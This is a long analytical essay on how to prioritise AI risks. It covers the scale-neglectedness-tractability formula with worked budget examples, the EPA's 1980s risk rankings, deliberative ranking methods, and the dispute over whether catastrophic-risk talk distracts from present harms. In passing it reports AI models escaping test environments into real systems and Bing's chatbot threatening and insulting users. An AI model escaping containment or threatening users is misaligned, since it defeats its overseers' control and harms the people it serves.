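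Critics point out that the formula's middle terms cancel, leaving the harm prevented per extra dollar. Anyone who knows that figure doesn't need the three factors. Splitting it up helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Many people skip the formula and give each factor a rough score, which makes double counting likely. For example, someone might rate a problem as tractable because hardly anyone has tried to solve it, then count the same fact again under neglectedness.

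Neglectedness is also a reason to prioritise a problem only if early work on it achieves more than later work. That is often true, since people tend to take the easiest steps first, but not for safeguards that work only when they are nearly complete. If half of the companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences, an attacker can buy from the other half. A problem may also be neglected because capable people looked at it and gave up. If nobody works on a problem, the formula divides by zero, which would put every newly invented risk at the top of the list.

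It is hard to say how much effort a risk already receives. Banks fight fraud whether or not the criminals use AI, and hospitals that watch for outbreaks would help against an engineered virus as well as a natural one. Counting only projects with "AI" in the title makes both risks look more neglected than they are.

One advantage of the formula over ranking by size is that it depends less on how the analyst groups the risks. Splitting a risk into two equal parts halves both the scale of each part and the effort already spent on it, so the harm prevented per extra dollar stays the same.

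### Dividing 100 units of effort

The formula applies to a small amount of extra effort. For a whole budget, an analyst needs to know how the return changes as the effort grows. Suppose an agency has 100 units of effort, which might be millions of dollars or years of staff time, to divide between two risks. Risk A has an expected harm of 1,000 and risk B has 200. After a units of effort on A and b units on B, the harm that remains is:

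A: 1,000 × exp(−0.005a)

B: 200 × exp(−0.05b)

Each unit of spending removes about 0.5 per cent of the remaining risk if it goes to A and about 5 per cent if it goes to B. The first unit therefore prevents about 5 units of harm if spent on A and about 10 if spent on B, so B should come first even though it is only a fifth as large.

After 14 units, about half of B is gone, and another unit there would prevent only about 5, the same as on A. From then on, the agency should divide its effort so that the next unit would prevent the same amount of harm on either risk:

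5 × exp(−0.005a) = 10 × exp(−0.05b), where a + b = 100

The solution is to give about 78 units to A and 22 to B. With this division, one more unit on either risk would prevent about 3.4. The table compares this with other divisions.

| Division of effort | Units for A | Units for B | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | 100 | 0 | 393 |
| Everything to B | 0 | 100 | 199 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 405 |
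| In proportion to expected harm | 83 | 17 | 454 |
| Best division | 78 | 22 | 456 |

The best division of effort gives most of it to the largest risk. Giving that risk all the effort prevents 14 per cent less harm than the best division, and also less than splitting the effort equally among the risks.

Dividing effort in proportion to expected harm does almost as well as the best division. Saeri and colleagues take the same rule from ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. It works here partly because small departures from the best division barely reduce the harm prevented, and partly by luck. If the agency had only 14 units, it would do best to spend them all on B, which would prevent about 101. Dividing them in proportion to expected harm would prevent about 79, and spending them all on A about 68.

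### When nobody knows how tractable the larger risk is

Nobody can say with any confidence how much a given amount of research would reduce a risk such as loss of control over AI. The mitigation scenario in the MIT and Queensland survey can't be used to estimate this, since it did not specify the safeguards or the effort behind them. In the example, this unknown effect is represented by the 0.005 in the formula for A. The next table shows how the best division changes with that number while everything about B stays the same. The last column gives the harm prevented if the agency keeps to the 78 and 22 units that were best for the original figure.

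| Rate at which A falls | Best division (A, B) | Harm prevented by best division | Harm prevented by 78 and 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 40, 60 | 210 | 172 |
| 0.001 | 53, 47 | 233 | 208 |
| 0.005 | 78, 22 | 456 | 456 |
| 0.01 | 83, 17 | 678 | 675 |
| 0.05 | 66, 34 | 1,127 | 1,113 |

The best share of effort to spend on A rises and then falls as effort becomes more effective against A. When effort does very little against A, much of it is better spent on B. When effort works extremely well, 66 units remove nearly all of A and the rest can go to B.

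Misjudging A's tractability matters little if A turns out to be easier to reduce than expected, but it matters more if A turns out to be harder. At a rate of 0.0005, an agency that put everything into A because it was the largest risk would prevent only 49 units of harm, less than a quarter of what it could have prevented.

Suppose the agency thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.009. The average is still 0.005, but the best division shifts slightly, to about 74 and 26, and prevents about 424 on average. If the agency could learn the true rate before dividing its effort, it would prevent about 437 on average. A study that found the true rate would be worth doing even if it used 4 of the 100 units. Meanwhile, the agency can start on B, since the first units should go there at either rate.

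### What happened when the EPA ranked its problems

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to choose among very different risks in the 1980s. It administered nine major laws, each with its own goals, and it rarely compared one programme with another. In 1987 it published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems. Morgenstern (1987), who directed the agency's policy analysis office, explains their method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*.

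Four groups each ranked the problems by one kind of harm: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare effects" such as poor visibility and damaged materials. They did not combine their rankings, and no problem ranked high on all four or low on all four.

The groups had less data than they had hoped and relied heavily on judgement. They had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, for example, but hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals might have belonged in the same category. They had to guess whether the 30 were the worst or only the ones scientists had studied first. Anyone who judges the danger of AI from the capabilities testers have examined faces the same problem.

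The EPA's priorities did not match the ranking. The agency was putting little effort into some relatively high risks, including indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses), damage to the ozone layer and global warming. It was putting a great deal into hazardous waste sites and underground storage tanks, which the groups ranked medium or low. Its priorities were closer to public opinion. In polls, chemical waste was among the public's greatest environmental concerns, while indoor air pollution and global warming were among the least.

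Morgenstern thought the ranking could suggest where the EPA should add effort but not where to cut it, so the ranking alone didn't justify moving money to the higher risks. The groups had ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, and a risk can be low because an agency works hard to contain it. His example is water pollution from industry and cities, which might return if the effort stopped. He thought waste sites were different because their risks looked low even without much past effort.

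The groups also did not assess how far each risk could be controlled. This kept the project manageable and made the staff who took part feel less threatened, because the results would not translate directly into priorities. It also meant the ranking could not show whether moving money would help.

Morgenstern still suspected that it would. He reasoned that the first steps against any problem usually achieve the most for the resources used, and that a neglected risk still has those steps left to take, such as research, public education and drafting laws. This is a version of the argument from neglectedness. He admitted that his office had not done the analysis to support his view.

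*Reducing Risk* (1990), by the EPA's scientific advisers, came closer to ranking actions. It recommended that the agency direct its efforts to the best opportunities for reducing the most serious remaining risks. But such advice was slow to have an effect. According to Konisky, a researcher at the think tank Resources for the Future, *Unfinished Business* did not immediately change how the public saw the risks or how the EPA spent its money. Congress had fixed many of the agency's tasks in law, so its staff could not simply move money to the problems they ranked highest. A ranking of AI risks will have as little effect if the people who make it have no say over budgets or legal duties.

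### The debate over "worst things first"

Finkel and Golding's *Worst Things First?* (1994) collects the arguments that supporters and critics of the EPA's approach made at a conference in Annapolis. Finkel's opening chapter describes a "hard" and a "soft" version of the approach. In the hard version, experts estimate the size of each risk and the cost of reducing it, then recommend whatever reduces risk most for the money. In the soft version, the public takes part from the start, and the ranking also reflects dread, mistrust, uncertainty and whether the risk is shared fairly.

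Finkel illustrates the hard version with an example from *Fortune* magazine. The United States was spending at least $6 billion a year on cleaning up hazardous waste sites, which probably caused fewer than 500 cancer deaths a year. It was spending about $100 million a year on indoor radon, which may have caused as many as 20,000. That comes to $12 million per potential victim for waste and $5,000 for radon.

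These figures divide spending by the number of deaths a hazard causes, not by the number the spending prevents. Suppose another $100 million for testing and ventilating houses would prevent 50 deaths from radon. Preventing each death would then cost $2 million, 400 times the $5,000 in the example. Radon might still be the better use of the money, but nobody could tell from the original figures. Likewise, a small budget for a large AI risk shows that the risk is neglected, but not that a larger budget would reduce it.

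Some critics wanted to rank solutions instead of risks. Nicholas Ashford, a specialist in technology policy, argued for a strategy based on innovation. A ranking that uses today's costs assumes today's technology, so a risk can look intractable only because nobody has had a reason to develop a remedy. For AI, a reliable way of detecting cloned voices could make fraud much easier to reduce than it looks now. But this approach requires judging solutions that don't exist yet, and the people who know most about them often hope to sell them.

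The biologist Barry Commoner argued for prevention because stopping the production of a pollutant had worked far better than trying to capture it afterwards. The EPA's scientific advisers also preferred prevention, partly because end-of-pipe controls can move pollution elsewhere and leave some of the risk in place. The nearest equivalent in AI is to keep a dangerous ability out of a model, for instance by removing certain material from its training data, instead of filtering its answers later. But prevention can also block good uses of the same knowledge. Removing everything about viruses from the training data, for example, would stop a model from helping attackers but also from helping researchers design vaccines.

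In *Unequal Environmental Protection*, the sociologist Bullard (1994) argued for considering environmental justice in these decisions. He was known for documenting how often waste facilities in the United States ended up in Black neighbourhoods. A national total does not show this kind of concentration. Suppose a waste site gives each of 2,000 neighbours a 1 in 500 chance of cancer, so about 4 will get it. An air pollutant gives each of 100 million people a 1 in 10 million chance, so about 10 will. The air pollutant does more harm in total, but each neighbour of the waste site faces a risk 20,000 times as high. Wrongful arrests caused by face recognition could have a similar pattern, with a small national total and a heavy burden on a few people.

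Other critics rejected the idea of a fixed budget. The campaign newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News questioned the claim that resources had suddenly become so scarce in 1994 that society had to rank its problems. The objection has some merit, because the amount available depends partly on policy. For example, a law that makes AI developers pay for safety tests adds resources without taking money from a fraud squad. But few people can test an advanced AI model, and time they spend on one risk is not available for another.

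The objections about solutions and prevention fit easily into the calculation with 100 units, because they add better options to the list. Fairness is harder to include, because an agency has to give extra weight to some people's harm or limit the risk that any one person may face, and either choice can mean preventing less harm in total.

### Rankings that people work out together

The soft version needs a way to bring in public values without turning the ranking into an opinion poll. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the deliberative method for ranking risks (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001, *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*) in response to weaknesses in earlier exercises. Those exercises had described risks inconsistently, and nobody had checked whether the rankings were valid or whether another group would reach the same results.

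The researchers first define the risks and choose features for comparing them, such as expected deaths, the worst plausible outcome and how well scientists understand the hazard. They write a short summary of each risk, using the same layout. Participants read the summaries and individually rank the risks, using their overall judgement. They also say how much each feature matters to them, which yields a second ranking that they can check against the first. Then they discuss the risks in small groups and agree on a joint ranking.

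*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method with 218 risk managers, who ranked the dangers to pupils at an imaginary school. Rankings from overall judgement were reasonably consistent with those from the weighted features. Different people and groups also arrived at similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which features mattered most. This is encouraging, but risk managers have similar training, and school dangers are much easier to summarise than an AI-aided epidemic.

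Terrorism and natural disasters are a closer match for AI, since they also range from common events to unprecedented ones. *Deliberative Risk Ranking to Inform Homeland Security Strategic Planning* applies the method to these risks. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations*, a study published through the research organisation RAND, compared the results with those of a national survey and found that the method produced better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias.

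The method has a serious limitation as a guide to dividing a budget, because it produces only an order. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* points out that an order doesn't show how large the risks are. Two neighbouring risks might be almost equal, or one might be 100 times as large as the other. The order doesn't show how tractable they are either. A panel on AI could partly avoid this problem by ranking packages of safeguards, each with a cost and an estimated effect. Hammitt notes that people who disagree about risks can sometimes agree on actions, because they value the actions for different reasons. For example, someone worried about job losses and someone worried about biological weapons might both support independent testing of new models.

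### How AI risks are linked

Many AI risks share causes, so work on one can affect others, although this section has so far assumed that it doesn't. The most important shared cause may be competition among developers. A company under competitive pressure may, for example, spend less on protecting its models from theft, and criminals can then use a stolen model for fraud or cyberattacks.

Saeri and colleagues describe this as a collective-action problem. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears all of the lost business, while most of the benefit goes to others. Each developer may therefore do less about safety than it would if its rivals matched it. They conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough without outside pressure such as regulation or liability.

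The value of reducing competition between developers is the sum of its effects on all the risks competition makes worse. Suppose competition accounts for a quarter of a risk of 400 units of harm, a third of a risk of 300 and half of a risk of 100. Its total contribution is 100 + 100 + 50, or 250 units. An agreement between developers that removed a fifth of the competition would prevent about 50 units if the effects were proportional. An analyst who listed competition as a separate risk of 250, next to the other three, would count the same harm twice.

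People tend to undervalue cross-cutting measures, which lower several risks at once, when they consider one risk at a time. Suppose three risks have expected harms of 300, 200 and 100 units. A specialised safeguard would lower the largest by 8 per cent, preventing 24 units of harm. For the same money, a cross-cutting measure would lower all three by 5 per cent, preventing 15 + 10 + 5, or 30 units. A team responsible only for the largest risk would choose the specialised safeguard, because it prevents 24 units of harm from that risk instead of 15, even though the cross-cutting measure prevents more harm in total.

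Saeri and colleagues think safeguards on the AI model itself could reduce several risks at once, because the same model can write malicious software, produce disinformation and help with weapons. Their examples include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, and better protection of the model's weights. They also argue that for the most severe risks, action by the businesses and people who use a model would be too late or too small. That is less true of everyday harms. For example, a bank can stop a fraud that uses a cloned voice by delaying an unusual payment, whichever model cloned the voice.

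Some safeguards lower one risk and raise another. Laws that cleaned up the air or water, for example, sometimes required controls that only moved the pollution elsewhere. In AI, limiting the most capable models to a few trusted organisations makes misuse harder but gives those organisations more power. Checking users' conversations for signs of an attack may catch an attacker but reduces everyone's privacy.

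An estimate of a safeguard's benefit should subtract any harm the safeguard adds. If monitoring lowers the risk of an attack from 300 units to 250 but adds 20 units of harm to privacy, it prevents 30 units overall. It might then rank below a weaker safeguard that prevents 35 units and has no side effects. The people who gain may also differ from those who lose, so a safeguard can be unfair even if it prevents more harm than it adds.

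### When to spread effort and when to concentrate it

In the example with 100 units, spreading the effort is best because each risk becomes harder to reduce as more effort goes into it. If the budget is small, or if each unit of effort reduces a risk by the same amount, it is better to put everything where the return is highest.

Concentrating effort is also better when a safeguard does nothing until it is nearly complete. Suppose three safeguards each need 45 units of effort to work, and each would then prevent 150 units of harm. An agency that divided 100 units of effort equally among them would prevent no harm, while one that completed two of them would prevent 300 units of harm and have 10 units of effort left over. Equal division is tempting because it might look fair in an annual report.

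Uncertainty by itself is a weaker reason to spread effort than people often assume. Investors divide their money among many companies to avoid large losses, and they accept a lower average return in exchange. Suppose each unit of effort prevents an average of 4 units of harm when spent on one risk and 3 when spent on another, no matter how much effort each risk has already received. Anyone who wants to prevent the most harm on average should put every unit into the first, even if the estimate of 4 is very uncertain. Dividing the effort makes it less likely that all of it will be wasted, but prevents less harm on average. Some people would accept that trade-off, especially if a failure could never be put right.

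A better argument for spreading funds across risks is that a small amount spent early on a poorly understood risk may show how tractable it is, and the agency can then adjust its spending. This works only if the agency is willing to stop funding projects that fail. The EPA's experience suggests that this is difficult, because established programmes gather staff, data and outside supporters who can defend their budgets, while new programmes have little data to support theirs.

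Spreading effort over several safeguards against the same risk can also help. One filter might miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests, while two weaker filters that cost the same in total each miss 20 per cent. If the two fail independently, only 4 per cent get past both. But if the same trick defeats both, as it might when they come from one developer and use similar methods, as many as 20 per cent could get through, and the single filter would be better.

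Society may need to spread its effort across risks even though many individual organisations should each concentrate on one. Suppose other funders have already put 90 units into risk A and 5 into risk B from the earlier example. A charity with 5 more units should give them all to B, where the next unit prevents about 8 units of harm, compared with about 3 on A. But if 20 charities with 5 units each reason this way without talking to each other, B will receive 100 more units, most of them wasted. Each charity therefore needs to know what the others plan to fund as well as what they have already funded.

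## Does attention to catastrophic risk take resources from present harms?

Money spent on one risk from a fixed budget can't be spent on another. Many critics believe that talk of AI catastrophe has already diverted money from helping the victims of present harms. This complaint became common in 2023, after more than 100 AI professors, along with company executives and others, signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority".

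Critics who call talk of catastrophic risk a distraction may mean that it lowers public concern about present harms, that it draws away money and skilled people, or that it uses up legislators' time. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false.

### The case for putting present harms first

Many people who put present harms first base their case on evidence. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, divides AI risks into an "observable" level (job losses, the amplification of bias and the concentration of power) and a "speculative" level (AI that keeps improving itself without human help, and superintelligent AI with harmful aims). He rates the tractability of superintelligence as near zero, because nobody can design rules for a machine that doesn't exist.

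El Louadi thinks treating the two levels alike causes three kinds of damage. Money and political attention go to unworkable rules, the largest companies escape competition and privacy law by posing as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

His two levels leave out an AI-aided biological attack, which has never happened but wouldn't require superintelligence. The line between the levels is also less clear than it looks. His figure of over 300 million jobs "at risk" is a forecast, not a count of jobs lost. On the speculative side, his evidence stops in November 2025, and developers have since disclosed that AI models got out of test environments and into real computer systems.

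Talk of catastrophe is also suspect because it may serve the companies that build AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collect versions of this argument from the press in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One is a *Nature* editorial, which warned that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, not from the technology itself.

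But companies' interests differ. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also wanted attention on current problems instead of speculation. One company may stress catastrophe to look responsible, while another may dismiss it to avoid rules on its largest models.

In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue that comparing bias and invasions of privacy with human annihilation makes these harms seem trifling, so the groups who suffer from them go unheard. They also criticise longtermism, the view that the wellbeing of future generations matters greatly because there may be so many people in them. They think fairness requires looking first at people who are disadvantaged now, and working with the communities that AI harms.

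### The case for putting catastrophe first

The main argument for paying attention to catastrophic risk is scale. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Extinction would also leave nobody to learn from the mistake, whereas a government that fails to stop biased hiring this year can try again next year.

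Some people in this camp think the reverse, that attention to present harms distracts from catastrophic risk. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that disputes over AI ethics have made "safety" a suspect word among American politicians, who then won't listen to warnings about extinction. The essay offers no data for this claim, so it is no better supported than the original complaint was in 2023.

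Few people hold either view without qualification. The 2023 statement put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and did not rank it above other harms from AI.

### The case for pursuing both

Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped to write that statement and collect signatures for it, soon answered the critics in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argued that present and future harms share root causes, such as developers' inability to make AI systems do exactly what they intend. An American health system, for example, used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm measured need by past spending, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. A far more capable system that pursued the wrong target could do much greater damage.

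The other causes are competition and weak accountability. Brauner and Chan point to Microsoft's hurried release of its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. They propose four remedies for both kinds of harm: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of developers, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety research relative to research that makes AI more capable. They concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

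In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and they want funders to judge every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose a study of rogue AI would prevent 3 units of harm and a study of biased hiring would prevent 5 for the same money. A fund that defines safety as the prevention of catastrophe has to choose the first, even though the second would prevent more harm.

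Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that research on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority under their approach. It would still come first, but only if it prevents more harm than other work, and they suspect that it doesn't. They also want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and conferences to accept both kinds of research.

The principle seems sound, but it assumes funders can recognise merit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that technical work is easier to assess when it concerns systems that already exist. A cautious funder might therefore favour present harms because the results are easier to check. A funder who multiplies small probabilities by billions of deaths might nearly always favour catastrophe. Separate funds for each kind of harm would protect some good work from either mistake. So the argument shows that a label is a poor reason to fund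 a project, but not that a single fund would do better than several.

### Public attention

The best evidence on public concern comes from three online experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

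Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants in the first experiment rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Those in the second rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be if they occurred. Those in the third gave all three ratings. The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the average ratings.

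| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two increases in the first row and the increase of 0.18 in the second remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing multiple hypotheses. Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it and, if anything, made them think AI more capable of immediate harm too.

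The fall of 0.42 is the only result that looks like distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and it fits the prediction of Jecker and colleagues because it concerns how serious present harms seem next to extinction. The third experiment was larger and found no such fall, but it wasn't an exact repeat. It had no British participants, and each person rated every statement instead of one picked at random from each category.

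People who have read five headlines may also react differently from people who have followed the subject for years. Because participants rated each harm separately, they could be very worried about all of them, whereas a newspaper editor has limited space on the front page. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes drew the suitably modest conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

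*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, gives another reason to doubt that extinction dominates public concern. It reports that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and that messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed did not agree on one main worry either.

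Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a 2023 analysis of search interest, policy and funding. In its search data, when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure normally varies), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The calculation assumes that nothing except general interest in AI drives both kinds of search. The analyst acknowledged that this was unrealistic and called the evidence weak.

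Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 article with Lazar and Howard, has since changed his mind. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as saying that he was wrong about distraction, and that he had decided this more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published. He thinks the fear of distraction has proved unfounded, both for individuals' opinions and for campaign groups' influence on policy. In his view, campaigners on AI ethics and AI safety have often benefited from each other's work, though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate.

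### Money and skilled people

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment studied readers, so it can't show what funders do. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts their result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible. The review treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

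The 2023 analysis found no sign that groups working on present harms were losing money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of publicity about the risk of human extinction from AI, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but gave no timetable.

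These are only a few grants to well-known organisations. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so a change in their priorities might not have shown up yet. The analyst also disclosed working in AI governance, closer to the people who worry about catastrophic risk.

Funding for work on present harms can also grow while its share of the total falls. Suppose it rises from $40 million to $60 million a year, while funding for work on catastrophe rises from $40 million to $140 million. Work on present harms now gets 30 per cent of the total instead of half. Whether it has lost any money depends on how donors would otherwise have spent the extra $100 million that went to work on catastrophe. If they would have spent it all on malaria, work on present harms has lost nothing. If $15 million of it would have gone to work on biased algorithms, work on present harms has lost $15 million,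 even though its funding grew. Nobody can observe what the donors would have done, so the totals alone can't settle the dispute.

Published research is a more recent, though indirect, measure of where skilled people work. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Safety research had clearly not pushed ethics out of these conferences. But "safety" here includes work on making ordinary systems reliable and secure, so the count doesn't show how many people study catastrophic risk. It also leaves out papers that appeared only online, including much safety research.

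Researchers in the two fields mostly collaborate within their own field and rarely engage with the other. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined researchers from the same group. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used an AI model to score how far 3,536 papers engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged, 59 papers as serious attempts to connect the fields, and 32 as attacks on the other side. The public quarrel therefore doesn't reflect what most of these researchers write about.

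Because of this separation, established researchers probably seldom move between safety and ethics, so growth in safety research may take few of them from ethics. New researchers have yet to choose a field, and they are likely to go where there are jobs. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that ethics and bias are far more prominent in academic research on generative AI, measured by citations, than in company research. If companies hire a growing share of AI researchers, work on bias could lose people even if catastrophic risk received no attention.

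### Legislative time

Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that politicians have neglected present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. A year later he signed both a narrower law on catastrophic risks and a law on companion chatbots.

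Members of the US Congress also introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes in the second half of 2023. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since introducing a bill takes far less time than passing one. Counting the hours committees spent on each kind of harm would test the claim better.

The clearest sign of displacement is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were already handling harms in those areas. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable because summits are a natural place to discuss global problems, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution. That defence works only if the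 other bodies have the money and authority to act.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but allow that some distraction may occur. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The examples in their paper are public and easy to check, but critics could choose others.

### Where the two still compete

Even when the same measure helps with both kinds of harm, part of the work is usually specific to one of them. Suppose an audit of an AI model for discrimination takes 500 hours and an audit for help with biological weapons also takes 500. Each includes 200 hours spent gaining access to the model and learning how it works. A joint audit would do that work only once, so it would take 800 hours instead of 1,000. But an auditor with only 600 hours would have 400 left for the two sets of tests, which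 need 600, and would have to drop some tests on discrimination or weapons.

The two aims can also favour different safeguards. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and abusive language from training data. This helps with present harms, but some theories of existential risk imply that it would be ineffective against that risk. Similarly, a law that applies only to the largest models may suit a regulator who fears loss of control, but it would miss a small, specialised system that wrongly denies people benefits. Newsom gave a similar reason for his 2024 veto, arguing that smaller models could prove just as harmful. A law could cover both kinds of system, but only if legislators wrote separate rules for each and funded their enforcement.

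Catastrophic risks and present harms compete most directly for resources inside a single organisation with fixed staff and a fixed remit. A government institute that may work only on security threats can't reassign its testers to work on discrimination, however strong the case. If its remit covers both, its director has to divide the testers' time between them, based on how likely and how severe the director thinks a catastrophe would be.

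## Which risks need action before the evidence is complete?

Once an agency has decided how much effort a risk deserves, it still has to decide when to act. Banks already have enough evidence to act against impersonation fraud. For an AI-aided epidemic or a loss of control over AI, the first conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe itself, so preventing either means acting on weaker evidence.

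### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. This creates what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may adopt measures that don't work or that do harm, and these can become entrenched. But waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists, puts more stress on the harm of waiting. The panel writes that governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to make them. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres added that the harm of waiting was growing. The panel still calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", because better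 tests, research into the inner workings of AI models and monitoring after release could produce evidence sooner.

Some of the missing evidence already exists. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, they keep much of this to themselves. Governments can get that evidence by requiring disclosure, but they can't use the law to find out whether future AI systems will stay under control.

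### What favours early action

Irreversible harm takes away the chance to correct a mistake. A regulator who underestimates fraud can tighten the rules next year, but tighter rules can't undo the deaths from an engineered epidemic. Some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, also become irreversible before any harm occurs. It therefore makes sense to demand more testing before a company publishes weights than before a release it can undo.

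A safeguard's lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it works. If a safeguard has a lead time of 30 months and clear signs of danger appear six months before the harm, the decision to build it has to come at least 24 months before those signs. Major laws typically take years, as Bengio and colleagues note, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace continued for the two years a law might take, systems could complete tasks 11 to 64 times as long.

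A long lead time is more dangerous when there is little warning. Employment statistics can show a gradual loss of entry-level work years before it reaches its full extent, but an attacker gives no notice. Capability tests can give some warning about AI, but they can't be relied on to do so. A good record can also mislead people. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recalls that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster, and that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

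Some safeguards work less well if they are delayed, because people build on whatever is already there. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses the early internet as an example. Its designers wrote the basic protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. A 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Policymakers dealt with incidents one by one, and by the time the internet became commercial, its security flaws were very hard to remove.

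It is less clear how much this delay cost. Bommasani and colleagues write that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but they also write that consumers lose 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP a year, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Stricter security might also have slowed the growth of a network that brought enormous benefits. The example shows that a chance to act can pass, but it does not show that acting would have had no drawbacks.

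### What favours waiting

A measure can be costly or harmful, especially if it rests on an early, mistaken idea of the technology. Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since made large gains by letting models use more computing power when answering. Bengio and colleagues note that this may make such thresholds less effective. A lawmaker who had waited could have taken these gains into account.

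*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, also warns that premature rules can backfire. It gives the example of airlines, where deregulation brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. This is weak evidence against early safety measures, because the United States deregulated fares and routes but kept its safety rules. Measures can also be hard to reverse, which is a better reason for caution. Companies invest in complying with a rule, auditors make a living from it, and both may resist its repeal.

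Waiting has value only if new evidence could change the decision, and it is more attractive when that evidence comes quickly. A controlled trial can answer a narrow question within months. But a government that waits a year to find out whether AI systems far beyond human ability would stay under control will probably know little more by the end.

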